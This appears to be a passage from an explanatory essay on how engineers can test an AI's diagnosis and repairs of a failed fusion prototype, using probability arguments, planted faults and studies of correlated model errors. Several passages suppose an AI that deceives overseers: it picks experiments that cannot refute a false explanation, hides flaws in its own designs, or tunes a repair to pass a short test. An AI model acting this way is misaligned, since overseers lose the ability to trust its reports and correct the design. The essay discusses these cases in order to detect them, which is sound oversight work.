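This is a large change for one afternoon with a camera, but there is still a one in three chance that the AI is wrong. If a second, independent test with the same 90% and 20% chances of success also succeeded, the probability that the explanation is right would rise to 90%. That test might use the small correction coils that many fusion machines have to cancel slight errors in the magnetic field. The second success counts in full only if the two tests would not both succeed for the same wrong reason. If a faulty camera had produced the band and the engineers just photographed the same stretch of wall again, the probability would stay at about 66%.

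Suppose the AI proposes its own test, predicting that physicists will find a distortion near coil 7 if they map the magnetic field in the empty vessel. The prediction will probably come true, because everyone agrees that the coil sits low. But the distortion should be there even if it is harmless and the real trouble is turbulence. If the rival explanations would pass this test 80% of the time, a success raises the probability of the explanation from 30% to only 33%.

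| Test | Chance of success if the AI is right | Chance of success if a rival is right | Explanation after a success | Explanation after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band of heat on the wall | 90% | 20% | 66% | 5% |
| Distorted field near coil 7 | 90% | 80% | 33% | 18% |

The strength of each result as evidence is the first chance divided by the second, which is 4.5 for the band of heat and 1.125 for the field map. The AI would need 13 successes in a row on independent tests as weak as the field map to gain as much support as the band of heat gives it. Engineers who count successes without checking what the rival explanations predicted could easily mistake a long run of weak successes for proof.

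### Who chooses the test

An AI that wanted to protect its explanation would propose something like the field map, but an honest AI might too. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models a version of a 1960 psychology experiment. The player sees three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, that fit a hidden rule, and tries to discover the rule by proposing other triples and being told whether they fit. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" will often try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Both fit, but the rule in the original experiment was any three increasing numbers, so triples like these could not expose the mistake. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have exposed it, because that triple fits too.

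All 11 models proposed more triples that fitted their current guess than contradicted it. Models that did this more tended to find the rule less often. Jhaveri and colleagues then gave them instructions that psychologists had developed for people, such as to pick one property of the last triple and try its opposite. Among the six models that reasoned at length before answering, the success rate rose from 42% to 56%. Results for the other five were mixed.

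Engineers should not reject a test just because the AI expects to pass it. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge an objection by the psychologists Klayman and Ha that such a test can still refute a guess that is too broad. Someone who guesses "increasing numbers" when the rule is "increasing even numbers" will discover the mistake by trying 1, 2, 3, which fits the guess but not the rule. The AI also expects to pass the heat test, which is a good test because the rivals would probably fail it.

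In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) argue that AI agents doing science should mainly look for ways a claim could fail. They point out that the evidence missing from a persuasive analysis is often a test that nobody ran. The engineers could apply this by letting the supporters of each rival explanation choose a test of the coil 7 explanation. A physicist who suspects turbulence, for example, has good reason to look for a measurement that would show that the AI is wrong.

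This matters even more if the AI is dishonest. Suppose it blames coil 7 but knows that the real cause is turbulence. It can then predict the machine's behavior very well and choose experiments where both explanations imply the same result, so its predictions would come true every time. That record is good evidence that the AI can predict the machine's behavior, but it is weak evidence that coil 7 caused the failure unless someone else chose the experiments.

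### Remove the cause and put it back

Moving a magnet coil takes months, so the engineers should look for a way to cancel its effect temporarily. Suppose the correction coils can cancel most of the distortion that the AI identified as the cause of the failure, and the AI predicts a gain between 5 and 7 with them on. The engineers switch them on, and the gain rises from 2 to 6. They should then switch them off again. If the gain stays at 6, something else changed between the runs, perhaps because each run leaves the vessel wall a little cleaner.

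A single improvement may also be luck. Suppose that the gain reaches 6 in one run out of ten, whether the correction coils are on or off. The engineers would then have a 10% chance of seeing an improvement the first time they switched the coils on. If they run the machine with the coils off, on, off and on, the chance that luck alone gives a low, a high, a low and a high gain is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.8%. At the invented rate of one test a week, this takes three weeks longer than a single run.

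Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured how much luck can matter when teams of AI agents retry web tasks they failed. When the researchers reran a failed task without repairing anything, the same failure recurred only 68% of the time, and it recurred in all three attempts in 41% of cases. Many published repair methods restart the whole task, so when the team succeeds, nobody can tell whether the repair worked or the agents happened to make different choices. Luan and colleagues therefore replayed the recorded run up to the suspected step, changed that step, and let the agents continue from there. A single such change repaired 20% of the failures, compared with at most 7% for methods that restarted the task up to three times.

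Engineers cannot reproduce a plasma exactly, but they can keep the fuel, heating and magnet currents as constant as possible and change only the correction.

Even a failure that engineers can remove and bring back at will may have more than one remedy. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also tested diagnoses of failed AI agents by changing the suspected step, and found that several different changes could each rescue the same run. They could confirm or refute only 30–60% of the suspected causes, depending on how hard the tasks were. When they re-examined 29 failures that other researchers had each blamed on a single step, they doubted the label in 14. Similarly, the correction coils might raise the gain by compensating for another coil's wrong shape, while the four millimeters at coil 7 did little harm. To check this, the engineers could try a correction of the same size aimed at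 a different coil, which should raise the gain much less if the AI is right.

### Measure the diagnostician with planted faults

Engineers learn little from testing one explanation about how far to trust the next one. They can plant faults to find out how good the AI is at diagnosis in general. A technician secretly turns down a power supply, shifts a probe or changes the fuel mixture, and the AI has to work out what is wrong from the readings. The technician should sometimes change nothing, to see whether the AI blames a healthy part. Some of the changes should also be harmless, because the dispute about coil 7 is over whether a real defect matters.

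Even if the AI finds all 20 planted faults, its true miss rate may be well above zero. If it misses a fraction *m* of such faults in the long run, its chance of finding all 20 is (1 − *m*)²⁰. That chance is 5% when *m* is about 14%, so the engineers can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 14%.

| Planted faults | Missed | Highest miss rate consistent with the result, at 95% confidence |
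|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 28% |
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |

Software testers also use planted faults to estimate how many real ones remain. If a tester finds 16 of 20 planted faults (80%) and 8 real ones, there are probably about 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10 real faults in total, which leaves about two to find. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024), a paper on testing computer vision, points out that this estimate assumes the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones, which is difficult to ensure.

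*Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) argues that planted errors give the best available estimate of the defects left in a program, even when each error changes only a single word or symbol. The argument relies on the hypothesis that tests which catch simple errors will also catch complicated ones. That may be reasonable for software, but it looks doubtful for a fusion machine, because a diagnostician who was excellent at finding each of NIF's faults separately might still have misjudged their combined effect.

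A machine that already has an unexplained fault is also a poor place to plant new ones. In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019), about a third of the simulated runs contained an accident before the researchers planted any faults. They could detect only planted faults with strong effects, so they used only those, and even random testing found every one. The prototype is already missing four-fifths of its fusion power, so a slightly weak heater would be hard to notice. The engineers would be tempted to plant large, obvious faults, which would make the AI look better than it is. They could instead plant subtler faults in separate equipment, or in a simulation of the machine working as planned.

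But the most important fault may be one that the AI introduced itself. The planted faults are other people's work, and *Self-Correction Bench* gives some reason to expect that models find those more easily than their own. An AI also has no reason to hide a fault that a technician inserted, so it could honestly find all 20 and still conceal a flaw in its own design. The engineers might test for this more directly by secretly inserting a flaw into one of the AI's own designs and asking why the simulated machine falls short. However, the AI may recognize that the flaw is not its own, and no number of these tests would measure what it does when it has a reason to hide a fault.

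### What a second AI's agreement is worth

The engineers may want to count a second AI's agreement as evidence, because asking another AI takes minutes and a run of the machine takes a week. But as the earlier calculation showed, that agreement is much weaker evidence if the two AIs tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose the second AI names the true cause half the time and otherwise picks one of ten wrong ones at random. If coil 7 is not the cause, the AI will name it only 5% of the time, so its agreement raises the explanation's probability from 30% to 81%. But mistakes are rarely so scattered. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. If the second AI shared the designing AI's mistakes to this extent, it would wrongly name coil 7 in 0.5 × 0.87 = 43.5% of cases where coil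 7 was not the cause. Its agreement would then raise the probability to only 33%, the same as the result of the field map. Multiple-choice questions about law are very different from plasma physics, but the comparison shows how much can depend on the easily overlooked assumption that the two AIs make mistakes independently.

Separate work does not guarantee independent mistakes, even among people. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same program, which decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed in a million tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as expected if the failures were independent.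 Some students had made the same errors in geometry, such as forgetting one of the ways in which three points can lie on a line. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may just be harder than others, so that different people make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which earlier use had cleared of ambiguities.

AI systems make mistakes there too. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI agents had written from the same specification, using different models and three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. To check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through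 all three. If the points are nearly in a line, that circle is enormous, although a small one would contain them. Ron and colleagues also traced some shared failures to an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure an angle. Combining programs still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 when three programs voted.

The designing AI's system description would serve as that specification. In the earlier circuit example, ten AI systems that reasoned perfectly from the false description would all have blamed M1, the multiplier that worked. A second AI should therefore work from the drawings and the raw readings, and people should check some of those against the machine. The neutral incident record in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* prevents one analyst's suspicion from influencing the others, but any mistake in the record would reach them all.

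Models can make the same mistakes even without a shared document, probably because they learn from much the same data in much the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong answers each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which limits the value of second opinions from the best systems available.

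A formula from survey statistics converts such correlations into a number of independent opinions:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of models and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models always err together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, while those of independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three newer models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on choosing the better of two answers. The models were right more than 90% of the time, but their errors were even more alike. *The Oracle's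 Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts and found a correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

| Group | Average correlation of errors | Effective number of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Three human forecasters | 0.1–0.3 | 1.9–2.5 |
| Three models forecasting | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Three models choosing the better answer (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
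| Nine models judging sentences (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |

Nobody has measured these correlations for diagnoses of a new machine. They might be lower, because a diagnosis of a plasma can be wrong in more ways than an answer to a multiple-choice question, or higher, if few people have written about the relevant effect.

Some choices of second AI are better than others. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, let AI-written programs vote in groups of three or five. These groups achieved 43–44% of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model had written all the programs. So using different models helps, but models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated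 Failure Across Language Models*, used a text-compression program to measure how differently 38 models write. After subtracting the overlap expected by chance, the pairs that differed most shared about half as many wrong answers as the pairs that differed least. The link was fairly weak, but engineers could run such a comparison before choosing a second AI.

Weaker models can add independence too. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger group was not always more accurate. On one set of questions, its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of the three newer models.

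Other AI systems are probably more useful for proposing explanations than for voting on them. In the study of Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A majority vote discards a correct answer that only one model gives. Engineers who added every model's answer to their list of rival explanations would keep that answer, and a test that distinguishes between them could then identify it.

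### When people cannot judge the test

This assumes that the engineers can recognize a test that distinguishes between explanations. The 90% and the 20% in the calculation are judgments about plasma physics, which they may not know well enough to make. If they ask the designing AI how likely rival explanations are to pass, they are trusting it again. The test may also be dangerous, as it would have been for the medieval lord to mix an unknown powder to find out what it did.

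They can often get round their lack of knowledge by asking the supporters of every explanation to predict the same measurement. Suppose that they write down these figures for a run with the correction coils on:

| Explanation | Predicted gain |
|---|---|
| Coil 7 is out of place | 5–7 |
| There is more turbulence than the AI allowed for | 1.9–2.3 |
| Wall material is contaminating the fuel | 1.8–2.2 |
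| The heater beams are off target | 2.0–2.5 |

The engineers can see that the first range does not overlap the others without understanding the plasma. If the gain is 6, the last three predictions have failed, and if it is 2.1, the first has. The engineers have to trust the measurement of gain, but they have already checked it against the heat in the cooling water. They also need each prediction to come from someone who wants that explanation to succeed, because the designing AI could discredit a rival explanation by making a foolish prediction for it.

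The real cause may be missing from the table. A narrower prediction gives some protection against this. If the AI had predicted a gain between 5.8 and 6.2, an unknown cause that could leave the gain anywhere from 0 to 10 with equal chance would match that prediction only 4% of the time. If the AI still had a 90% chance of passing when its explanation was right, one success would raise the explanation's probability from 30% to 91%, about as much as two successes did before.

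The objection holds when the competing explanations all predict the same results. The AI may say that coil 7 has the wrong shape, while a rival explanation is that the theory of turbulence is wrong. If both predict the same readings on every instrument at every setting the machine allows, no test with the existing equipment can tell them apart. The engineers would need a new instrument, a new coil or better physics, and until they had one, they could prefer the AI's explanation only on trust.

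Some tests, such as pointing a camera at the wall during an ordinary run, add almost no risk beyond what the engineers have already accepted. A test that changes the machine is riskier, but they can limit the possible harm without understanding the design. They can fill the vessel with ordinary hydrogen, which hardly fuses at all, cap the heater power and the magnet currents, keep people out of the building, and raise each setting in small steps. With hydrogen they could still measure whether the plasma holds its heat longer when the correction coils are on, which is the important part of the AI's claim.

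These limits work only if the fault shows up within them. If the prototype behaves as predicted up to half power and goes wrong only when the fuel heats itself strongly, no hydrogen run will reproduce the problem. The engineers would have to test at full power, perhaps in a state the machine has never been in, and rely on the AI's assurance that the machine will survive. Trial and error requires that people can recover from the errors, so they should refuse the test when a single run could destroy the machine or injure someone, even if that leaves the explanation untested.

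## Repair the design, change it or start again

The third step of the argument for trusting the AI is that people need a diagnosis to repair the machine, but they may not have to repair it. They could scrap the fusion prototype and ask for a different design, just as most people replace a cheap toaster without asking what went wrong. They could also tell the designing AI that the gain was 2 and let it change the design until the gain rises. Even a repair doesn't always need a settled diagnosis. For example, SpaceX flew again after correcting every cause of its rocket failure that NASA's reviewers thought credible.

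### What each choice costs

Suppose a new prototype costs $500 million and has a 25% chance of working. People would need four of them on average to get one that works (1 ÷ 0.25), which comes to $2 billion. A round of diagnosis and repair on the existing machine costs $100 million and succeeds 30% of the time, so a working machine costs about $333 million that way. The comparison changes if prototypes are cheap. (All of these figures are invented, as are the others for the prototype below.)

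| | Cost of one attempt | Chance of success | Average cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prototype, expensive machine | $500 million | 25% | $2 billion |
| Round of repair, expensive machine | $100 million | 30% | $333 million |
| New prototype, cheap machine | $1 million | 25% | $4 million |
| Round of repair, cheap machine | $2 million | 30% | $6.7 million |

For the cheap machine, nobody needs to know why the first one failed, and nobody has to believe the AI's account of it.

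The $333 million assumes that a tenth round of repair is as likely to work as the first. But each failed repair is evidence that the machine may be beyond repair. Suppose there is a 50% chance that engineers can repair it at all and, if they can, each round works 60% of the time. The first round still has a 30% chance, but the later ones are less promising:

| Round | Chance that the machine is repairable, before the round | Chance that the round works |
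|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% |
| 2 | 29% | 17% |
| 3 | 14% | 8% |
| 4 | 6% | 4% |

If starting again costs $2 billion on average, a $100 million repair is worth trying only while its chance of success is above 5% (100 ÷ 2,000). The engineers should therefore give up on repairs after three failed rounds. If they would also try to repair later prototypes, starting again costs only about $1.1 billion on average, and they should give up after two failed rounds.

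### When every design has the same flaw

The cost estimate for starting again also assumes that each new prototype has an independent 25% chance of success. But the same AI designed them all, and if it used a wrong assumption about turbulence, every design may depend on that assumption.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that all the AI's designs share a fatal flaw. If they don't, each prototype works 25% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that four in a row fail is then 0.75⁴ = 32%, whereas with a shared flaw it is 100%. After four failures, the chance of a shared flaw is

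0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.32) = 76%

| Prototypes that have failed | Money spent | Chance of a shared flaw | Chance that the next one works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 1 | $0.5 billion | 57% | 11% |
| 2 | $1 billion | 64% | 9% |
| 3 | $1.5 billion | 70% | 7% |
| 4 | $2 billion | 76% | 6% |

Four prototypes have failed at a total cost of $2 billion, which on average should have been enough to produce a working machine. The chance that the next one will work is now lower than it was at the start. If the prototypes share a flaw, building more of them will not help.

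This has happened with real machines, though small ones. In *RoboBuilder*, Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to design robots from snap-together bricks, motors and a 3D-printed part. Each robot had to cross an obstacle such as a ramp, a wall, a gap or a rope. The researchers built 15 designs that had passed in a simulator based on public data about the parts. None crossed the real course in 44 tries. If each design had independently had a 25% chance of crossing, all 15 would have failed only about 1% of the time.

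The shared flaw was in the simulator. In reality, tires gripped the boards less than in simulation, gears slid out of mesh, and one kind of pin held less than a fifth of the assumed load. An AI agent asked for simple bench tests, such as tilting the course boards and hanging bricks from a joint until it gave way. The agent then adjusted the simulator until its results matched measurements and videos of real runs. Agents used the corrected simulator to design new robots, and 66% of those that passed in simulation also crossed the real course.

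A diagnosis can be worth paying for even if people have decided to scrap the machine. If the engineers found and removed a shared flaw after four failed prototypes, the fifth would have a 25% chance of working instead of 6%. They could also ask a different AI for the next design, but the studies of correlated errors suggest it may well make the same mistake. A design that relied on different physics, or at least on separately developed simulation code, would help more.

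### Revising the design from its test results

The easiest alternative to diagnosing the failure is to give the AI the test score and ask for a better design. A score shows which of two designs did better, but it seldom shows what to change.

In *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had language models design machines in a video game where players build vehicles, catapults and other machines out of blocks. The models wrote a list of parts and attachments, the game simulated the machine, and the models revised it. Details of the run, such as the path of a projectile or which parts broke, helped more than a score alone. With only the score, it was often unclear which attachment or support had caused the failure.

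Zhang and colleagues also trained a small open model using simulator scores as the reward. Its best machines improved, but mostly through small changes to the positions of parts and supports, and it rarely found a different mechanism. In a separate comparison, people with little experience of the game moved between quick trials and larger redesigns, whereas the AI agents tended to keep editing their first idea. If the prototype's magnetic field has the wrong overall shape, an AI that works this way might spend years making small adjustments to the coils and only raise the gain from 2 to 3.

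Models do better with more detailed feedback. For *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025), Guo, Li and colleagues wrote 101 design tasks from nine branches of engineering. The best model, OpenAI's o3, passed 34% of them without feedback. On a subset of 71 tasks, it passed almost 60% after ten rounds in which it received its score, performance measurements and logs. But no model passed any of the analog circuit tasks at first, and the ones that were retried still failed after ten rounds. Feedback seems to help much more when a model nearly understands a problem than when it lacks the necessary knowledge.

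Later rounds bring fewer and smaller improvements. *Frontier-Eng* (2026) gave nine models 100 rounds each on 47 tasks, such as charging a battery quickly without damaging it. The chance of an improvement in round *t* was roughly proportional to 1/*t*. If it were exactly 1/*t*, the first ten rounds would bring about 2.9 improvements and the next ninety only about 2.3. The size of the *k*th improvement was roughly proportional to 1/*k*, so the third would be about a third as large as the first.

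An AI can need far fewer rounds if it works out why a design performs as it does. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026), an agent had only 15 simulations to improve a magnesium stent, a tiny tube that holds an artery open, by changing about 1,650 values in its computer model. It cut the measure of strain by a third, using $19 of language model calls. An industrial optimizer starting from the original stent cut it by only a tenth before it stopped improving. The optimizer could refine a shape but not find a fundamentally different one, so it did better when it started from one of the agent's redesigns, cutting strain to 20% below the original stent's. The study covered only one part, and others may be harder.

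All of these revisions took place in simulation, but Nehme and colleagues gave AI agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, videos of their robots failing on real courses. Eighteen robots had failed at the two easier levels of difficulty. After one round of redesign, 13 of them crossed, which raised the share of successful robots from 73% to 93%. When a robot had failed partway, the agent usually replaced the mechanism (7 of 9 cases), and all seven new mechanisms worked. When a robot had barely started, the agent usually adjusted the existing machine (also 7 of 9), and five of those seven worked.

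The agents did diagnose these failures. Each had to record where the real run departed from the simulated one, which part was involved, and whether the design, the simulator or the build was at fault. But no person had to decide whether the record was right, because the researchers could rebuild the robot and try it again. A typical robot has 114 pieces and takes about 80 minutes to assemble. When rebuilding is this quick, step 3 is wrong about people, because they can get a working repair without a diagnosis they understand or trust.

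With a $500 million prototype, nearly all the rounds would have to take place in simulation, and the simulation has already predicted a gain of 10 for a machine that gives 2. If its physics is wrong, revising the design there will only produce more designs that work only in simulation. Nehme and colleagues sensibly let an agent change its copy of the simulator but counted the change only if the failed robot then failed in simulation too. The engineers should likewise insist that the simulation gives a gain of about 2 for the prototype as built before anyone uses it to look for a design that gives 10. Many wrong corrections could also produce a 2, so the corrected simulation should match the temperatures and densities from several runs as well, including some that the AI has not seen.

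### Repairs that hide the fault

Suppose the AI revises the heater settings and the gain rises to 10. The new settings may have raised the measured gain without fixing the fault that made the machine fail.

It can do this by *tuning to the test*. If the test measures gain for two seconds, the AI may find settings that push the gain to 10 for those two seconds, after which the plasma collapses. An AI that sees only the score can do this without any dishonesty, because nothing after the two seconds affects the score. *Frontier-Eng* includes a task in which an AI controls the cooling, batteries and workload of a data center. A policy that suits summer may fail in winter, so the scoring covers four scenarios with different seasons and power supplies.

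Luck can have the same effect if people allow enough attempts. Suppose a faulty prototype has a 5% chance of passing on any given day, perhaps because the vessel wall is sometimes unusually clean. If the AI proposes 20 useless revisions and the engineers test each one once, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass (1 − 0.95²⁰). If one does, they will keep it and think they have repaired the machine.

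The other way is *compensation*, in which a control system works harder to cancel the fault's effects. A car with a slow puncture will still pass a short road test if the driver pumps up the tire beforehand. A control system can make similar corrections continuously without anyone noticing.

Thea Energy, a New Jersey company, has shown how well this can work with magnets. It is developing stellarators that use many small, flat magnets instead of a few large, twisted ones. *Prototyping and Test of the “Canis” 3x3 Magnet Array* (Nash, Gates and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on nine superconducting magnets in a square grid. The team deliberately installed the center magnet at a tilt of about 2.8 degrees. Software estimated the tilt from magnetic sensor readings and adjusted the control system's targets. The typical error in the field at the chosen points fell from 0.73% to 0.14%.

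In another test, the team short-circuited part of a magnet at the edge of the grid. Each magnet contains five pairs of coil layers, and the short circuit disabled one pair. The control system drove more current through the rest, and the field error rose by no more than 0.17 percentage points.

The fault showed up in this magnet's current, not in its field. If the four remaining pairs had to produce the field of all five, they needed about 5/4 of the usual current, or 188 amperes instead of 150. That was within the array's limit of 250 amperes. It was also safe for the superconductor, which stops superconducting above a critical current. The magnets normally ran at about 28% of that critical current, and the fault would have raised this to roughly 35%.

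The same fault could be serious in a machine with a smaller margin. Thea's preliminary magnet for Eos, the stellarator it plans to have running by 2030, has ten pairs of layers and would typically run at 80% of the critical current. By the same rough arithmetic, losing one pair would raise this to 89%, and losing two to 100%. The control system might hold the field steady until the magnet failed.

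### When compensation is good engineering

For some machines, however, compensating for errors is the better design. Stellarator builders have traditionally tried to make every coil almost perfect. Nash and colleagues say that three stellarator projects with twisted coils, including Wendelstein 7-X, went well over budget and schedule, partly because the coils were so complicated. One of the three, at Princeton, was canceled. *Overview of the Helios Design* (2025), which describes Thea's planned power plant, proposes 324 small shaping magnets with separately controlled currents. Builders could then work to much looser tolerances, because operators could correct errors afterward by adjusting the currents.

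The difficulty doesn't disappear, though. In the American Nuclear Society's *Thea Energy collaborates with AI companies to develop stellarator digital twin* (2026), Gates says the company has moved the complexity from the coils into the control system. People then need to understand and check that system.

The tilted magnet was safe to correct in software for several reasons. The team had caused the fault itself, so it knew what was wrong, and the software measured the tilt before correcting for it. The magnets had plenty of spare current. The team could also check the field with an instrument outside the control loop. *Prototyping and Test of the “Canis” HTS Planar Coil Array* (Nash, Gates and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe that scans the field 25 centimeters from the magnets. An outside check is important because a control system that relies on a bad sensor will hold the wrong field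 while its own readings look correct.

Suppose the prototype's correction coils bring the gain to 10, but only by running at 90% of their maximum current, and nobody knows why they need so much. If the cause is a support that is slowly bending, and the coils need another 2% of their maximum every month, the machine will work for five months and then begin to fail again. In the meantime, the coils will have little current to spare for correcting any other disturbance. The gain will stay at 10 until then, so the engineers will have to watch the correction current to detect the problem before the machine fails.

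### What to ask for before accepting a repair

People can ask for evidence that a repair will last, no matter who made it or whether anyone can explain it. A single reading of 10 under the original test conditions is not enough, because the AI may have used those conditions to find the repair.

The engineers should first test the machine under new conditions. For example, they could run it for longer, at a slightly different fuel density, after a week's shutdown or with different operators. They should choose some of these conditions themselves and not tell the AI in advance. Nehme and colleagues ran a similar check in simulation. Before they rebuilt a robot, its redesign had to pass at least three of five simulations that randomly varied motor speed, torque and timing, as well as any parameters the agent was unsure of. Four redesigns passed but still failed on the real course. The others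 succeeded on the same course where the agents had watched the original robots fail, so the researchers describe the result as recovery from a known failure, not as evidence about new courses.

One success shouldn't count for much. Nehme and colleagues passed a robot if it crossed in any one of up to three tries. That rule may be fair for a benchmark, but a robot that crosses only 30% of the time would pass 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). If it had to cross three times in a row, it would pass less than 3% of the time. Fusion engineers have good reason to ask for several runs, because attempts to repeat the National Ignition Facility's record shot of 2021 fell far short of it.

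The engineers should also check that the repair has restored the safety margins. They can do this without understanding the design if the specification gives a normal value and a limit for each current, temperature and stress. If a repaired prototype reaches a gain of 10 with one coil at 95% of its limit instead of the planned 60%, something is still wrong. The engineers could also turn the compensation down in small steps to see how much the machine depends on it.

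An AI that works toward a score may use up any margin that the score doesn't protect. When Nehme and colleagues asked for lighter versions of robots that already passed, the agents typically cut them to 52–70% of their original mass by removing structure that the obstacle didn't require. In *Physics-in-the-Loop* (2026), AI agents designed mechanical parts with feedback from stress simulations. Their first drafts were stronger than necessary, and several rounds of feedback brought the safety factor down into the target range. This was acceptable because someone had set a lower limit. An AI asked to raise a prototype's gain needs similar limits for the magnets and the vessel.

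Finally, they should *repeat the tests that the machine passed before the repair*, because a change that fixes one problem can cause another. In the robot study, every agent could get across nine or ten of the ten easiest obstacles by designing a separate robot for each. When the agents had to design one robot for all ten, the best crossed six. Bumps required high clearance, the bridge required a narrow machine, and the rope required a light one that could hang. Similarly, re-aiming the heater beams might raise the prototype's gain but overheat part of the wall. The engineers should repeat the low-power runs, the wall-temperature measurements and the emergency shutdown.

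Simulations need this check too. Each robot agent corrected its own copy of the simulator to reproduce one failure, and nobody checked the correction against videos of other robots. A correction that explains one failed run may make the simulator predict ten successful runs wrongly. Those runs are already on file, so checking them takes almost no extra work.

If people want to build a second machine, they also need to know whether the repair belongs in the drawings or only in the first machine's settings. Suppose coil 7 really was four millimeters too low, and the AI found correction currents that cancel the error. In a copy with the coil in the right place, those currents would distort a correct field. Engineers who knew only that the settings worked would have to search for new ones for each machine.
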